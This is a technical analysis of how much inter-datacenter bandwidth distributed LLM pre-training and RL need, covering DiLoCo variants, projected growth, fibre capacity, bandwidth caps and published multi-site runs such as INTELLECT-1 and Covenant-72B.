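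Generating rollouts can take more chip time than training on them, even though generating a token takes only a third as much arithmetic as training on it. Epoch AI explains that the speed of the chips' memory limits text generation, so it takes more chip time than its arithmetic suggests. INTELLECT-2 also discarded many rollouts. Its training method compares several attempts at the same problem, and the comparison is useless if they all succeed or all fail. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the rollout share to grow as models take on harder problems and fewer attempts succeed.

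If other runs divide their compute the same way, about four-fifths of RL compute can run at distant sites on modest links. A developer that spent half its compute on RL could then place 40% of its total compute at those sites before pre-training needed any traffic between sites.

### When the trainer outgrows one site

The other fifth of RL compute, the trainer, needs a fast network only within a single site as long as it fits there. If the trainer uses a fifth of the power, an 800-megawatt site, the largest that Epoch AI found in its power search, could support an RL run of about 4 gigawatts, with 3.2 gigawatts of rollouts elsewhere. A 10-gigawatt run would need 2 gigawatts for the trainer, so it would have to split the update step among at least three sites.

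Those sites would have to combine their updates, as in pre-training. If the 671-billion-parameter model made eight updates in each 10-minute step, as INTELLECT-2 did, exchanging 16-bit gradients at every update would take 143 Gbps, even if the sites sent data continuously while computing. This is 16 times the bandwidth needed for a full weight refresh and about 800 times that needed to send only the changes.

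DiLoCo can reduce the bandwidth that reinforcement learning needs, but the trainers have to synchronise much more often than in pre-training. Miahi and Belilovsky trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with four trainers and found that the longest stable interval between synchronisations was eight updates for three of the models and four for the other. The rollout machines received new weights only when the trainers synchronised, so at longer intervals their weights fell too far behind each trainer's own copy. Within these limits, DiLoCo's accuracy on maths problems was close to that of data-parallel training in most tests.

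They then compressed the traffic with error feedback, sending only the entries large enough to change a BF16 weight. This saves less than it does for weight refreshes, because the outer optimizer needs each entry at 32 bits and about 4% to 5% of entries are large enough to send. It still reduced the data for the 7-billion-parameter model from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB per round. The compressed version sometimes learned more slowly at first, but its final result was within the random variation between runs.

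Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that the 7-billion-parameter model, with 50 seconds of computing between exchanges, needs 44 Gbps to reach 90% utilisation with DiLoCo and 2.6 Gbps with the compressed version. The compressed version still needs 13 times the 0.2 Gbps that keeps a rollout site up to date. If the same compression worked for the 671-billion-parameter model, synchronising the trainers every eight updates would take about 2.1 Gbps with full overlap, compared with 0.18 Gbps for refreshing a rollout site. Nobody has published a test of this method above 7 billion parameters or with more than four trainers.

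## How faster chips and larger clusters raise the bandwidth needed

The matching bandwidth, W = F·b / (6·B·H), rises in proportion to F, the sites' combined useful speed. If a developer buys faster chips and changes nothing else, each step finishes sooner and the same number of weights has to cross the link more often, so a link that was fast enough for one training run can be far too slow for the next.

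Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which Epoch AI rates at about 10^15 FLOP per second each in 16-bit arithmetic. The rating for Nvidia's 2026 generation, Vera Rubin, is 35 times higher, but in 4-bit arithmetic. If Meta replaced its chips one for one and got the full 35-fold speedup, each training step would take 0.18 seconds instead of 6.2. Two sites synchronising at every step would then need about 37 Tbps between them instead of 1 Tbps.

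The bandwidth needed between datacenters grows because developers' computing power increases faster than the batch size they can use efficiently. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* attributes the growing difficulty of decentralized training to models getting bigger every year, but for dense models, size alone doesn't change the bandwidth needed.

### One year of growth

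The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The compute used for the largest runs grows fivefold a year, the recent rate according to Epoch AI.
- Runs stay the same length, so the cluster's speed also grows fivefold.
- Developers divide the extra compute equally between parameters and tokens, following the usual "Chinchilla" scaling rule. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so each grows by √5, or about 2.2 times.
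- The batch grows with the square root of the number of tokens, as Bergsma and colleagues found for the critical batch size. That makes it 1.5 times larger.

The table applies one year of this growth to Meta's run, split between two sites that synchronise at every step.

| Quantity | Meta's run | One year of growth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4×10^25 FLOP | 2×10^26 FLOP | 5× |
| Parameters | 405 billion | 906 billion | 2.2× |
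| Tokens | 16.5 trillion | 37 trillion | 2.2× |
| Batch | 16 million tokens | 24 million tokens | 1.5× |
| Time per step | 6.2 seconds | 4.1 seconds | 0.67× |
| Gradient at 16 bits | 6.5 terabits | 14.5 terabits | 2.2× |
| Matching bandwidth | 1.0 Tbps | 3.5 Tbps | 3.3× |

The sites have to send 2.2 times as much data in two-thirds of the time. Under these assumptions, the bandwidth needed grows with the 3/4 power of the run's compute. The bandwidth DiLoCo needs grows just as fast if the synchronisation interval stays fixed.

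Epoch AI made a similar calculation for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet. The sites computed for about 38 minutes between synchronisations that took 7 minutes. If they had computed and synchronised at the same time, the same model could have trained on a link about five times slower. On the original link, this overlap would allow a model only about 2.7 times larger, because a larger model would also train on a larger cluster, with shorter rounds. Epoch AI assumed that the batch size grows more slowly, in proportion to the number of tokens to the power 0.3. On that assumption, a fivefold increase in compute needs 3.9 times the bandwidth.

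### How much the assumptions matter

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Growth in bandwidth per year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3× | 420× |
| Compute grows 4× a year | 2.8× | 180× |
| Runs get 20% longer each year | 2.8× | 170× |
| Batch grows as tokens^0.38 | 3.7× | 670× |
| Batch grows as tokens^0.69 | 2.9× | 200× |
| All extra compute goes to tokens | 2.2× | 56× |
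| All extra compute goes to parameters | 5× | 3,125× |

The first two alternatives come from Epoch AI's 2024 study, which estimated that compute was growing fourfold each year and found that notable training runs had lengthened by 20% a year since 2010. Labs have good reason to avoid much longer runs, because a model that takes a year to train may be obsolete by the time it is finished.

The two batch-size exponents are the lowest and highest in Schaipp's comparison of laws for the best batch size. Such exponents are hard to measure. He got 0.58 when he fitted a simple power law to one set of published runs, but 0.47 after leaving out the runs with the most tokens. This difference only changes the annual growth in needed bandwidth from 3.1 times to 3.4 times.

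The split of extra compute between parameters and tokens matters more. A developer with a slow link could put most of it into tokens, which allows larger batches. Bergsma and colleagues found some support for this in small models. Among models trained with large batches, those with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter beat those with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter on both compute and training time.

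Developers may run out of text to add. If the number of training tokens grew 2.2-fold a year from Meta's 16.5 trillion, it would pass 500 trillion, Epoch AI's estimate of the text on the indexed web, in a little over four years. Developers would then need synthetic data or other kinds of data. If they stopped adding tokens instead, the batch would stop growing too, and the bandwidth requirement would rise fivefold a year.

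### Chips and their network ports

Inside a site, the network grows with the cluster because every chip comes with its own network connection. The table compares the peak speed of Nvidia's recent chips with the speed of those connections. It leaves out NVLink, the much faster network within a rack.

| Generation | Arithmetic | FLOP per second per GPU | Network per GPU | FLOP per bit of network capacity |
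|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 8-bit | 5×10^15 | 400 Gbps | 12,500 |
| GB200 | 4-bit | 10×10^15 | 400 Gbps | 25,000 |
| GB300 | 8-bit | 5×10^15 | 800 Gbps | 6,250 |
| GB300 | 4-bit | 10–15×10^15 | 800 Gbps | 12,500–18,750 |
| Vera Rubin | 4-bit | 35×10^15 | 1,600 Gbps | 21,900 |

The GB200 figures come from Epoch AI and Nvidia's specifications. Nvidia's headline 8-bit figure is twice as high, apparently because it includes the speedup from a feature that skips zeros. The GB300's network speed comes from Nvidia, and its arithmetic speeds come from SemiAnalysis. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* lists the GB300's lower 4-bit figure for training on that generation, and 35×10^15 for Vera Rubin. Vera Rubin's network speed comes from Nvidia.

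From the GB200 to Vera Rubin, network speed quadrupled while 4-bit arithmetic became 3.5 times faster. But a developer who also moves from 8-bit to 4-bit training gets seven times the arithmetic speed, outpacing the network. Actual speedups may be smaller than the ratings suggest. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an engineer's notes on the new system, describes the 3.5-fold training speedup as Nvidia's claim and predicts that most existing software will run 1.5 to 2 times faster than on the GB300. Nvidia also claims that Vera Rubin can train a model with a quarter as many GPUs as the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. If so, a Vera Rubin cluster would have half the total port capacity of the GB300 cluster it replaced.

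According to Epoch AI, the largest training run that H100s could do efficiently was smaller than the largest for their predecessor, the A100, because the H100's network and memory had improved less than its arithmetic speed.

The fibre between sites, or a cap on its use, would still limit traffic before the ports did. In Meta's run, the chips performed about 6 million useful FLOP for every bit of gradient. If Vera Rubin chips at two sites did the same work at 30% of their peak speed, each site's ports could send nearly 500 times as much data as the gradient exchange required.

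### What fibre can carry without a cap

Long-distance fibre carries many signals at once, each on its own wavelength of light. Epoch AI takes 800 Gbps per wavelength and 64 wavelengths per fibre pair as current standards, which gives 51.2 Tbps per pair. An ordinary 288-strand cable has 144 pairs and could carry about 7.4 Pbps in each direction.

The switches at each end of the connection are improving more slowly than the bandwidth needed is growing. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that switch bandwidth was growing 1.4 to 1.6 times a year. Its example switch handled 51.2 Tbps, and Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* lists a 2026 Nvidia switch at 102.4 Tbps, which is consistent with the lower end of that range. At 1.5 times a year, capacity per switch would grow about 8-fold in five years, while the bandwidth needed would grow 420-fold.

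Developers can make up the difference by installing more switches and fibre. Five years of growth would take Meta's run to about 10^29 FLOP, close to the 2×10^29 that Epoch AI projected for the largest runs of 2030. The run's matching bandwidth would then be about 440 Tbps, and limiting the slowdown to 5% without overlapping communication and computation would take about 8.3 Pbps. Epoch AI expected that developers could build links of 4 to 20 Pbps by 2030.

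Even if fibre did not improve, 8.3 Pbps would need only about 160 pairs. At Epoch AI's prices, those would cost about $9,000 per kilometre, compared with $53,000 for burying the cable. A mixture-of-experts model with 18 times as many total parameters as active ones would need about 20 cables. Laying them would be a large construction project, but a small part of the cost of a cluster worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

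A cap strict enough to restrict DiLoCo would allow only a tiny fraction of this capacity. With H = 100, 4-bit numbers and full overlap, Meta's run would need 2.6 Gbps, about 1/300 of a single wavelength. Better optics would therefore not help a developer under such a cap, who could only change how the run uses the link.

### How far better methods can offset growth

At 3.3-fold growth per year, any saving in bandwidth corresponds to a number of months before growth has used it up.

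| Change | Bandwidth saved | Growth offset |
|---|---|---|
| Double the batch | 2× | 7 months |
| Send 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 4× | 14 months |
| Then send only 25% of the entries, with their positions | 2.2× | 8 months |
| Raise H from 100 to 300 | 3× | 11 months |
| Raise H from 1 to 100 | 100× | 3.8 years |

Sending 4-bit numbers every 100 steps cuts the bandwidth needed 400-fold, which would offset almost five years of growth. But a developer can make this saving only once, and further savings carry more risk to the model's quality.

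Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the chips' speed, so sites that still exchange 16-bit gradients, as in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, need about twice the bandwidth. Exchanging 8-bit gradients cancels that increase. The precision of the traffic cannot fall much further, because 2-bit traffic badly damaged the model in the Decoupled DiLoCo tests.

Charles and colleagues' tests suggested that larger models may tolerate longer intervals. But offsetting 3.3-fold yearly growth through the interval alone would mean raising H from 100 to about 42,000 in five years. A run with 7.5 million steps would then synchronise about 180 times, compared with about 10,000 times for Meta's run at H = 100. Researchers have tried intervals of about a thousand steps only with small models.

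Larger batches are another possibility. The square-root law gives a critical batch of about 100 million tokens for Meta's token budget, six times the batch estimated for its run. A batch that large would offset about 18 months of growth, but by Bergsma and colleagues' formula the run would need about 70% more tokens to reach the same loss. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* found that Muon and SOAP kept their quality at batches of up to 100 million tokens, so a better optimizer might avoid much of that increase.

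### A fixed cap and one that grows with compute

Once a link is saturated, adding chips doesn't speed up training. If R is the capped bandwidth and the sites send data continuously, the most useful computing they can do is

6·B·H·R / b FLOP per second.

Neither the chips' speed nor the size of a dense model appears in this expression. A developer could still use the spare chips for rollouts or synthetic data.

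The batch can grow a little as the run grows, so for a given run length the largest run the link can support is proportional to (R·H/b)^(4/3). Halving the bandwidth cap makes the largest run 2.5 times smaller, and cutting it to a tenth makes it 22 times smaller. Better methods that raise H or lower b have the same effect as raising the cap by the same factor. With a cap of 2.6 Gbps, raising H to 300 and sending a quarter of the entries would increase the largest run from Meta's 4×10^25 FLOP to about 5×10^26, roughly the compute used for Grok 4. This assumes two sites, a dense model and no loss of quality.

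The table compares a cap fixed at 2.6 Gbps with one that starts there and rises in proportion to the developer's compute. Both cases use H = 100, 4-bit numbers and full overlap throughout.

| Years | Compute of the run | Bandwidth needed | U with the fixed cap | Cap that rises with compute | Rising cap relative to need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4×10^25 FLOP | 2.6 Gbps | 100% | 2.6 Gbps | 1× |
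| 1 | 2×10^26 | 8.7 Gbps | 30% | 13 Gbps | 1.5× |
| 2 | 10^27 | 29 Gbps | 9% | 65 Gbps | 2.2× |
| 3 | 5×10^27 | 98 Gbps | 2.7% | 330 Gbps | 3.3× |
| 4 | 2.5×10^28 | 330 Gbps | 0.8% | 1.6 Tbps | 5× |
| 5 | 1.25×10^29 | 1.1 Tbps | 0.2% | 8.2 Tbps | 7.5× |

After five years, a 72-day run under the fixed cap would take more than 80 years. In practice the developer would train a smaller model or change the method, so the cap in effect limits the size of multi-site runs. This limit becomes stricter relative to the frontier only while compute grows faster than methods improve.

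A bandwidth cap that rises in proportion to compute would become looser each year, because batches grow and larger batches reduce the bandwidth needed per unit of compute. To constrain the largest runs equally from year to year, the cap would have to rise in proportion to compute to the power 3/4, or 3.3-fold a year at compute's current growth rate.

Tying a bandwidth cap to installed compute would also create ways around it. A developer could raise its allowance by installing chips to serve users, then switch them to training. The allowance would also depend on the numerical precision at which the rule rated chips. The GB300 is rated at 5×10^15 FLOP per second at 8 bits and 15×10^15 at 4 bits, so using the 4-bit rating would triple the allowance for the same chips.

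## What reported multi-site runs show

Most of the figures so far come from simulations, arithmetic or controlled experiments on small models. Developers have also trained models across real sites, and those runs can test the predictions about lost time and, in a few cases, lost quality.

The table lists the main runs, with empty cells where no figure is available. Most of the FLOP figures assume six FLOP per parameter per token. In several open runs, each replica was a single server with eight GPUs (a *node*), so these runs often had more replicas than sites.

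| Run | Date | Sites | Parameters | FLOP | Method | Inter-site bandwidth | U | Quality against a single-site baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 2024 | Several datacenters | | | | | | |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | Several datacenters | | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 2025 | Several nearby buildings | | | Data-parallel | | | |
| Nvidia's test | May 2025 | 2, about 1,000 km apart | 340 billion | | Similar to data-parallel | | | |
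| OpenDiLoCo (Prime Intellect) | July 2024 | 4 nodes | 1.1 billion | | DiLoCo, H = 125 | | | About 20% more compute for the same perplexity |
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | Oct–Nov 2024 | Up to 8, on 3 continents | 10 billion | 6×10^22 | DiLoCo, H = 100, 8-bit | 0.5–4 Gbps | 83–96% | |
| Protocol Model (Pluralis) | 2025 | Internet | 8 billion | 6×10^22 to 6×10^23 | Layers split between machines | | | |
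| Consilience (Nous Research) | 2025 | Internet | 40 billion | 3×10^23 | DeMo, H = 1 | | | |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 2026 | About 17 nodes, internet | 72 billion | 5×10^23 | SparseLoCo, H = 30 | 0.5 Gbps down, 0.11 Gbps up | 94.5% | |
| Google's 12B test | 2026 | 4 US regions | 12 billion | | Decoupled DiLoCo, H = 24 | 2–5 Gbps | Close to 100% | |
| Three supercomputers | 2026 | 3, up to 7,400 km apart | 0.6 billion | 1.4×10^19 | DiLoCo, H = 100 | | 68%, in a test at one site | Loss 0.21 higher |

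### Frontier runs on private fibre

The largest runs are the least documented. According to Epoch AI, Google used data-parallel training to train Gemini 2.5 across several datacenter buildings close to one another. The network between buildings that close may be almost as fast as the network inside each one, so this run is weak evidence about distant sites.

Nvidia's May 2025 test covered about 1,000 km. The gradients of its 340-billion-parameter model come to 5.4 terabits at 16 bits per parameter, so sending them in one second would take 5.4 Tbps. The test shows that training at this distance is possible, but without the step time and the link's bandwidth, we can't tell how much bandwidth it needs.

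Microsoft is building the most ambitious network of this kind, intended to link large datacenters in different regions for joint training runs. Its Fairwater site in Wisconsin is due to draw several gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the Fairwater site in Atlanta could deliver about 3×10^20 useful FLOP per second in training. If two sites of that speed trained a dense model together, synchronising at every step with batches of 100 million tokens, the matching bandwidth would be 16 Tbps, or 8% of the capacity of the MAREA cable. A company that can lay its own fibre has little reason to accept DiLoCo's quality penalty to avoid needing 16 Tbps.

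Data-parallel runs like Gemini 2.5 could test the predicted compute utilisation if the companies published their step times and bandwidths. Public information about frontier pre-training in 2026 is no better. Cursor's Composer 2, a well-documented commercial run across regions, used its distant clusters to generate rollouts.

### Time lost in INTELLECT-1

The open runs are much better documented. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10-billion-parameter model that 30 contributors helped train on a trillion tokens. The run started with four nodes and grew to 14, with up to 112 Nvidia H100 chips. Each node trained alone for 100 steps, about 38 minutes, and then exchanged 8-bit outer gradients with the others.

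| Location of the nodes | Median time per exchange | U | Share of the chips' rated speed achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 0 | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

The last column is an independent check on utilisation and falls in the same proportion. The report states elsewhere that communication took only 2% to 10% of training time, but the global figure in the table is 17%.

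These times are consistent with the links' bandwidth. With 14 nodes in a one-way ring, each link carries 149 gigabits per exchange. Moving that much in 469 seconds takes 0.32 Gbps, less than the 0.5 Gbps of the slowest links. The slowest link limits the speed of the whole ring, so the software repeatedly measured the connections and ordered the nodes to avoid the worst ones. Jaghouar and colleagues also found that their private-network software slowed intercontinental transfers. Some exchanges took twice the median time.

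Spreading the same traffic over the 38 minutes of computing would take 65 Mbps and could have avoided nearly all of the waiting.

The run also took longer than its utilisation implies. The last fifth of training began at step 74,700, which implies about 93,000 steps in total, or 930 rounds. Even if every round had taken 46 minutes, as at the slowest, global speed, the run would have taken about 30 days, but it lasted 42.

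Restarts and pauses probably explain much of the difference. Whenever a node joined, the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current model. When four of 12 nodes failed at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy. A company with dedicated sites would have fewer interruptions, but a developer who plans around 83% utilisation could still finish much later than expected.

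### A doubtful bandwidth figure for Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports better utilisation with a model seven times larger. Anyone with a server of at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join the run, and a blockchain system paid contributors for useful work. Each node trained for 30 steps and then shared a compressed update. With 20 nodes, each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds for everything else, so utilisation was 94.5%.

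The stated link speeds don't fit this result. Each node sent 1/64 of the entries in its outer gradient, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, which comes to about 16 gigabits for 72 billion parameters. Every node needed the updates from the 19 others, about 300 gigabits in total. Downloading them at the reported limit of 500 megabits per second would take 10 minutes instead of 70 seconds, and utilisation would be at most 67%.

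The reported limits may have been in megabytes rather than megabits. At 500 megabytes per second, or 4 Gbps, the downloads would take 75 seconds, close to the reported time. An earlier test with 8 billion parameters and 15 nodes has a similar discrepancy. Its reported communication time was 12 seconds at the same limits, but the downloads alone would take 49 seconds at 500 megabits per second and 6 seconds at 500 megabytes per second. Until the units are confirmed, it is safer to read the 94.5% as a result for a 4 Gbps link.

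SparseLoCo also saves less download traffic than its compression ratio suggests. Lidin and colleagues report a ratio of more than 146 compared with sending every entry at 32 bits. But each node downloads a separate message from every other node, whereas in a ring all-reduce it downloads the equivalent of fewer than two copies of the model. With 20 nodes, SparseLoCo's download traffic is only about seven times smaller than that of a 16-bit ring all-reduce that synchronizes at the same interval. Its upload traffic is about 140 times smaller, because each node uploads its update once to cloud storage, and the storage provider distributes it. A cap on a site's outgoing traffic would therefore restrict SparseLoCo far less than a cap on its incoming traffic.

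The run lost more compute to open participation than to the network links. An average of 24.4 nodes submitted updates each round, but the system used updates from only 16.9, so about 31% of the submitted work did not contribute to the model. The system kept spare nodes to replace any that dropped out, and it rejected poor or suspicious updates. A single company training at its own sites would not need these measures.

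### Google's four-region test and the supercomputers

Google's 12-billion-parameter run is the best test of communicating while computation continues. The team connected eight replicas in four US regions at 2 to 5 Gbps, which Douillard notes existing links between datacenters can usually supply. Training steps took about as long as they did with all eight replicas in one datacenter.

Data-parallel training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", since nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for it. The slowdown is still consistent with the team's finding that each Decoupled DiLoCo synchronisation fitted within a single step. Decoupled DiLoCo sends the model in 24 fragments, one per step, so if sending a full set of gradients takes 19 times as long as computing a step, sending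 one fragment at the same precision takes about 0.8 steps.

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* tested the utilisation formula directly by measuring the time per round at three intervals, using two groups of chips, both on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland.

| Interval H | Computing per round | Overhead per round | Overhead as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 236 seconds | 112 seconds | 32.2% |
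| 1,000 | 1,774 seconds | 107 seconds | 5.7% |
| 2,000 | 3,602 seconds | 116 seconds | 3.1% |

As H increases, the computing time grows roughly in proportion while the overhead hardly changes, as the formula assumes. But bandwidth probably caused little of this overhead. The model was only 1.4 GB, so sending it out and back in about 95 seconds takes 0.24 Gbps. The software packed the weights as 310 pieces, and writing them to a single file instead cut the overhead by 14 seconds in a separate test.

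Uneven hardware caused a much larger slowdown in the real two-site run, between LUMI and the Dutch supercomputer Snellius. The baseline run, on Snellius alone, processed 192,000 tokens per second and finished in 5 hours 41 minutes. The two sites together processed 55,000 tokens per second and took 19 hours 48 minutes. In one unbalanced test, the faster site sat idle for 75% of the computing phase. Giving it more work per step cut its idle time to 8%. A badly divided batch can therefore make two sites slower than one, whatever the bandwidth.

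### The runs with a matched baseline

Only two runs in the table have a published comparison with single-site training on the same task. One had roughly the penalty predicted from controlled experiments, and the other had a much larger one.

The closer match is OpenDiLoCo, Prime Intellect's reproduction of DiLoCo before INTELLECT-1. In a comment on Matrice Jacobine's post *INTELLECT-1 Release* (2024), Vladimir Nesov reads its results as showing that a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on four nodes that synchronised every 125 steps needed about 20% more compute to match the perplexity of a single cluster. The single cluster used the same total batch and synchronised at every step. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 times the compute for eight replicas implies about 1.3 times for four, if each doubling of the replicas multiplies the compute by the same factor. The measured penalty is smaller, even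 though the nodes synchronised less often than in the experiments behind that estimate. However, the 20% figure is one reading of a graph from one small run.

Loss rose far more in the supercomputer runs. It was 0.21 above the baseline in the three-site run and 0.29 above it in the two-site run, which had a perplexity of 37.5. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, loss rose by only 0.02 for a 500-million-parameter model with two replicas and the same synchronization interval.

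Poor tuning probably caused much of this gap. A higher peak learning rate lowered the baseline's perplexity from 28.2 to 24.5, or its loss by 0.14, so the training settings were far from the best. The study took DiLoCo's outer settings from the 2023 paper, which had tuned them for a different model, batch size and interval. In the three-site run, LUMI and the American supercomputer Frontier also trained together and then dropped out, leaving Snellius to continue alone.

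The study also suggests that its results look worse because its baseline was stricter than usual. An earlier system called Photon appeared to beat centralised training on the same number of tokens, but it took about eight times as many optimizer steps. The supercomputer study matched the steps and total batch size as well as the tokens, which removes that advantage. This explains why its results look worse than Photon's, but not why they are worse than those of Charles and colleagues, whose comparison also fixed the total batch size and tokens. The study is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong in an untuned run than of the loss a skilled developer would see.

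Both comparisons also used models of about a billion parameters or fewer, so they can't confirm the most important prediction, that the penalty stays small in much larger models.

### Comparisons with other published models

The larger runs can be compared only loosely with models that other developers trained on different data. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters, so on size alone it should score between Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which also trained on a trillion tokens. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 37.5, compared with 35.1 for LLaMA-7B and 46.9 for LLaMA-13B. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it scored 52.1, compared with 50.4 and 56.1. Both scores were closer to the smaller model's, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, INTELLECT-1 scored below both models. A moderate loss from training across sites could produce this pattern, but so could the different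 data mix.

Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 more favourably. It estimates a score of about 98 on its index of AI capabilities, similar to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model trained with a similar amount of compute at about the same time. This suggests that the total efficiency loss was modest, though a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model is an odd baseline for a 10-billion-parameter general model.

Lidin and colleagues tested several models in the same way on seven benchmarks. The table gives the average scores, calculated from their results.

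| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6×10^23 | 57.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Centralised | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 0.8×10^23 | 61.3 |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | 69.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | Centralised | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5×10^23 | 69.3 |
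| LLaMA-2-70B | Centralised | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4×10^23 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B matched K2 with about 13% less compute and came within two points of LLaMA-2-70B, which used 1.8 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are not fully controlled, because the models used different data, tokenizers and training recipes. Covenant-72B is the newest of the three, so it may have had better training data, which could mask a substantial efficiency loss from limited bandwidth.

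LLaMA-2-70B used about 1.5 times K2's compute and averaged two points more, so a method that wasted a third of its compute might lower the average by about two points. A penalty of that size could go unnoticed, because Covenant-72B was 4.9 points ahead of K2 on one benchmark and 4.0 behind on another. These results rule out a collapse in quality at 72 billion parameters and about 17 replicas, which is valuable because no controlled test comes close to that size. They cannot distinguish a penalty of zero from Epoch AI's 1.5-fold estimate.

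The Covenant-72B team also had to lower the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 when the loss stopped improving after about 110,000 steps. A developer who relied only on settings from small models might have missed the need for this change.

Consilience has nearly six times as many parameters as LLaMA-2-7B but scored 12 points lower on average. It was trained with DeMo, which synchronises compressed updates at every step, so long intervals between synchronisations cannot be the cause. The compression or the training data might be responsible, but there is no way to tell without a baseline trained on the same data.

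In Google's announcement, Douillard describes the 12-billion-parameter run and gives average benchmark scores of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for conventional training. These scores probably come from a smaller experiment, because 64.4% is also the average score of the 5-billion-parameter data-parallel model in the technical paper. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the paper reports only speed.

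Fine-tuning the 5-billion-parameter models afterwards gave mixed results. On a school maths test, the data-parallel model scored 23.8 and two Decoupled DiLoCo models scored 35.4 and 28.7. On a harder knowledge test, the data-parallel model scored 21.4 and the Decoupled DiLoCo models scored 18.6 and 18.3. Differences this large in both directions are mostly noise, which would hide the effect of a 1% change in loss.

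### How far the open runs are from the frontier

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and INTELLECT-1 about an eight-thousandth. Epoch AI calculates that the compute used by the largest decentralised training projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years.

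Epoch AI doubts that decentralized training runs will catch up with frontier runs this decade, mainly because volunteers are unlikely to supply enough chips. The largest active network it found was running at 9×10^17 FLOP per second in December 2025, about 300 times less than a frontier datacenter. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4×10^18 FLOP per second, enough for a training run of about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The size of these runs was therefore limited more by how much hardware people contributed than by the network links.

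For the same reason, their high utilisation would not carry over to a frontier run on the same links. With full overlap, INTELLECT-1 would need 35 Mbps between neighbouring nodes if half its traffic went each way round the ring. At the same interval and precision, Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B would need 5.2 Gbps, about 150 times as much, because the model is 40 times larger and Meta's cluster finished each step almost four times faster.

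In one respect, though, the open runs were a harder test than a frontier developer would face. INTELLECT-1 had up to 14 replicas and Covenant-72B up to 20, each on a single server. A company with two or three large sites would have only one replica at each, trained on thousands of chips, and fewer replicas meant a smaller penalty in nearly every controlled experiment.

Frontier models may also differ in architecture. The open pre-training runs in the table with known designs all used dense models, as did Google's 12-billion-parameter test, while many of the largest models use mixtures of experts. Google also ran a controlled test on a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters and eight replicas. Decoupled DiLoCo scored 67.9 on text and 55.1 on vision, compared with 68.4 and 54.9 for data-parallel training. The scores were close even though each replica could balance the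 work among its experts only locally, but no published multi-site run has tried this at a larger scale.

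## Expressing the losses as one compute multiplier

Slow links leave chips idle during a training run and reduce model quality. Developers measure idle time as a percentage and model quality as loss or benchmark scores. To compare two training methods on the same link, a developer needs to express both effects in one unit. Compute works well as that unit because any multi-site run can be matched with a smaller single-site run that produces an equally good model.

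The *effective-compute multiplier* (E) is the size of that smaller run as a fraction of the multi-site run. If eight sites have enough chips for 10^26 FLOP in the time available, and one site could reach the same loss with 6×10^25, E is 0.6. It is the product of two numbers:

E = U × Q.

U is compute utilisation, as before. Q, the *quality factor*, is the compute a single-site run would need to reach the same loss, divided by the compute the multi-site run used. Some researchers instead report 1/Q, the *compute cost*, so a quality factor of 0.8 is a compute cost of 1.25.

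### Converting loss into compute

A scaling law can convert a difference in loss into a difference in compute. Charles and colleagues found that the loss of data-parallel training falls roughly as N^(−0.0953), where N is the number of parameters. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so a run takes 6 × N × 20N = 120·N² FLOP. Since compute grows as N², loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.0477. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.2%.

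Inverting this relation gives the quality factor:

Q = (single-site loss / multi-site loss)^(2/0.0953), and 2/0.0953 is about 21.

A training run that ends with a 1% higher loss therefore needs 1.01^21, or about 1.23, times as much compute to reach the lower loss. In effect, it wastes 19% of its compute.

The table applies this to Charles and colleagues' measurements. The last column compares each run with a single DiLoCo replica instead.

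| Parameters | Replicas | Loss relative to data-parallel | Compute cost relative to data-parallel | Compute cost relative to one DiLoCo replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 8 | +3.9% | 2.23 | 2.27 |
| 550 million | 8 | +1.7% | 1.42 | 1.52 |
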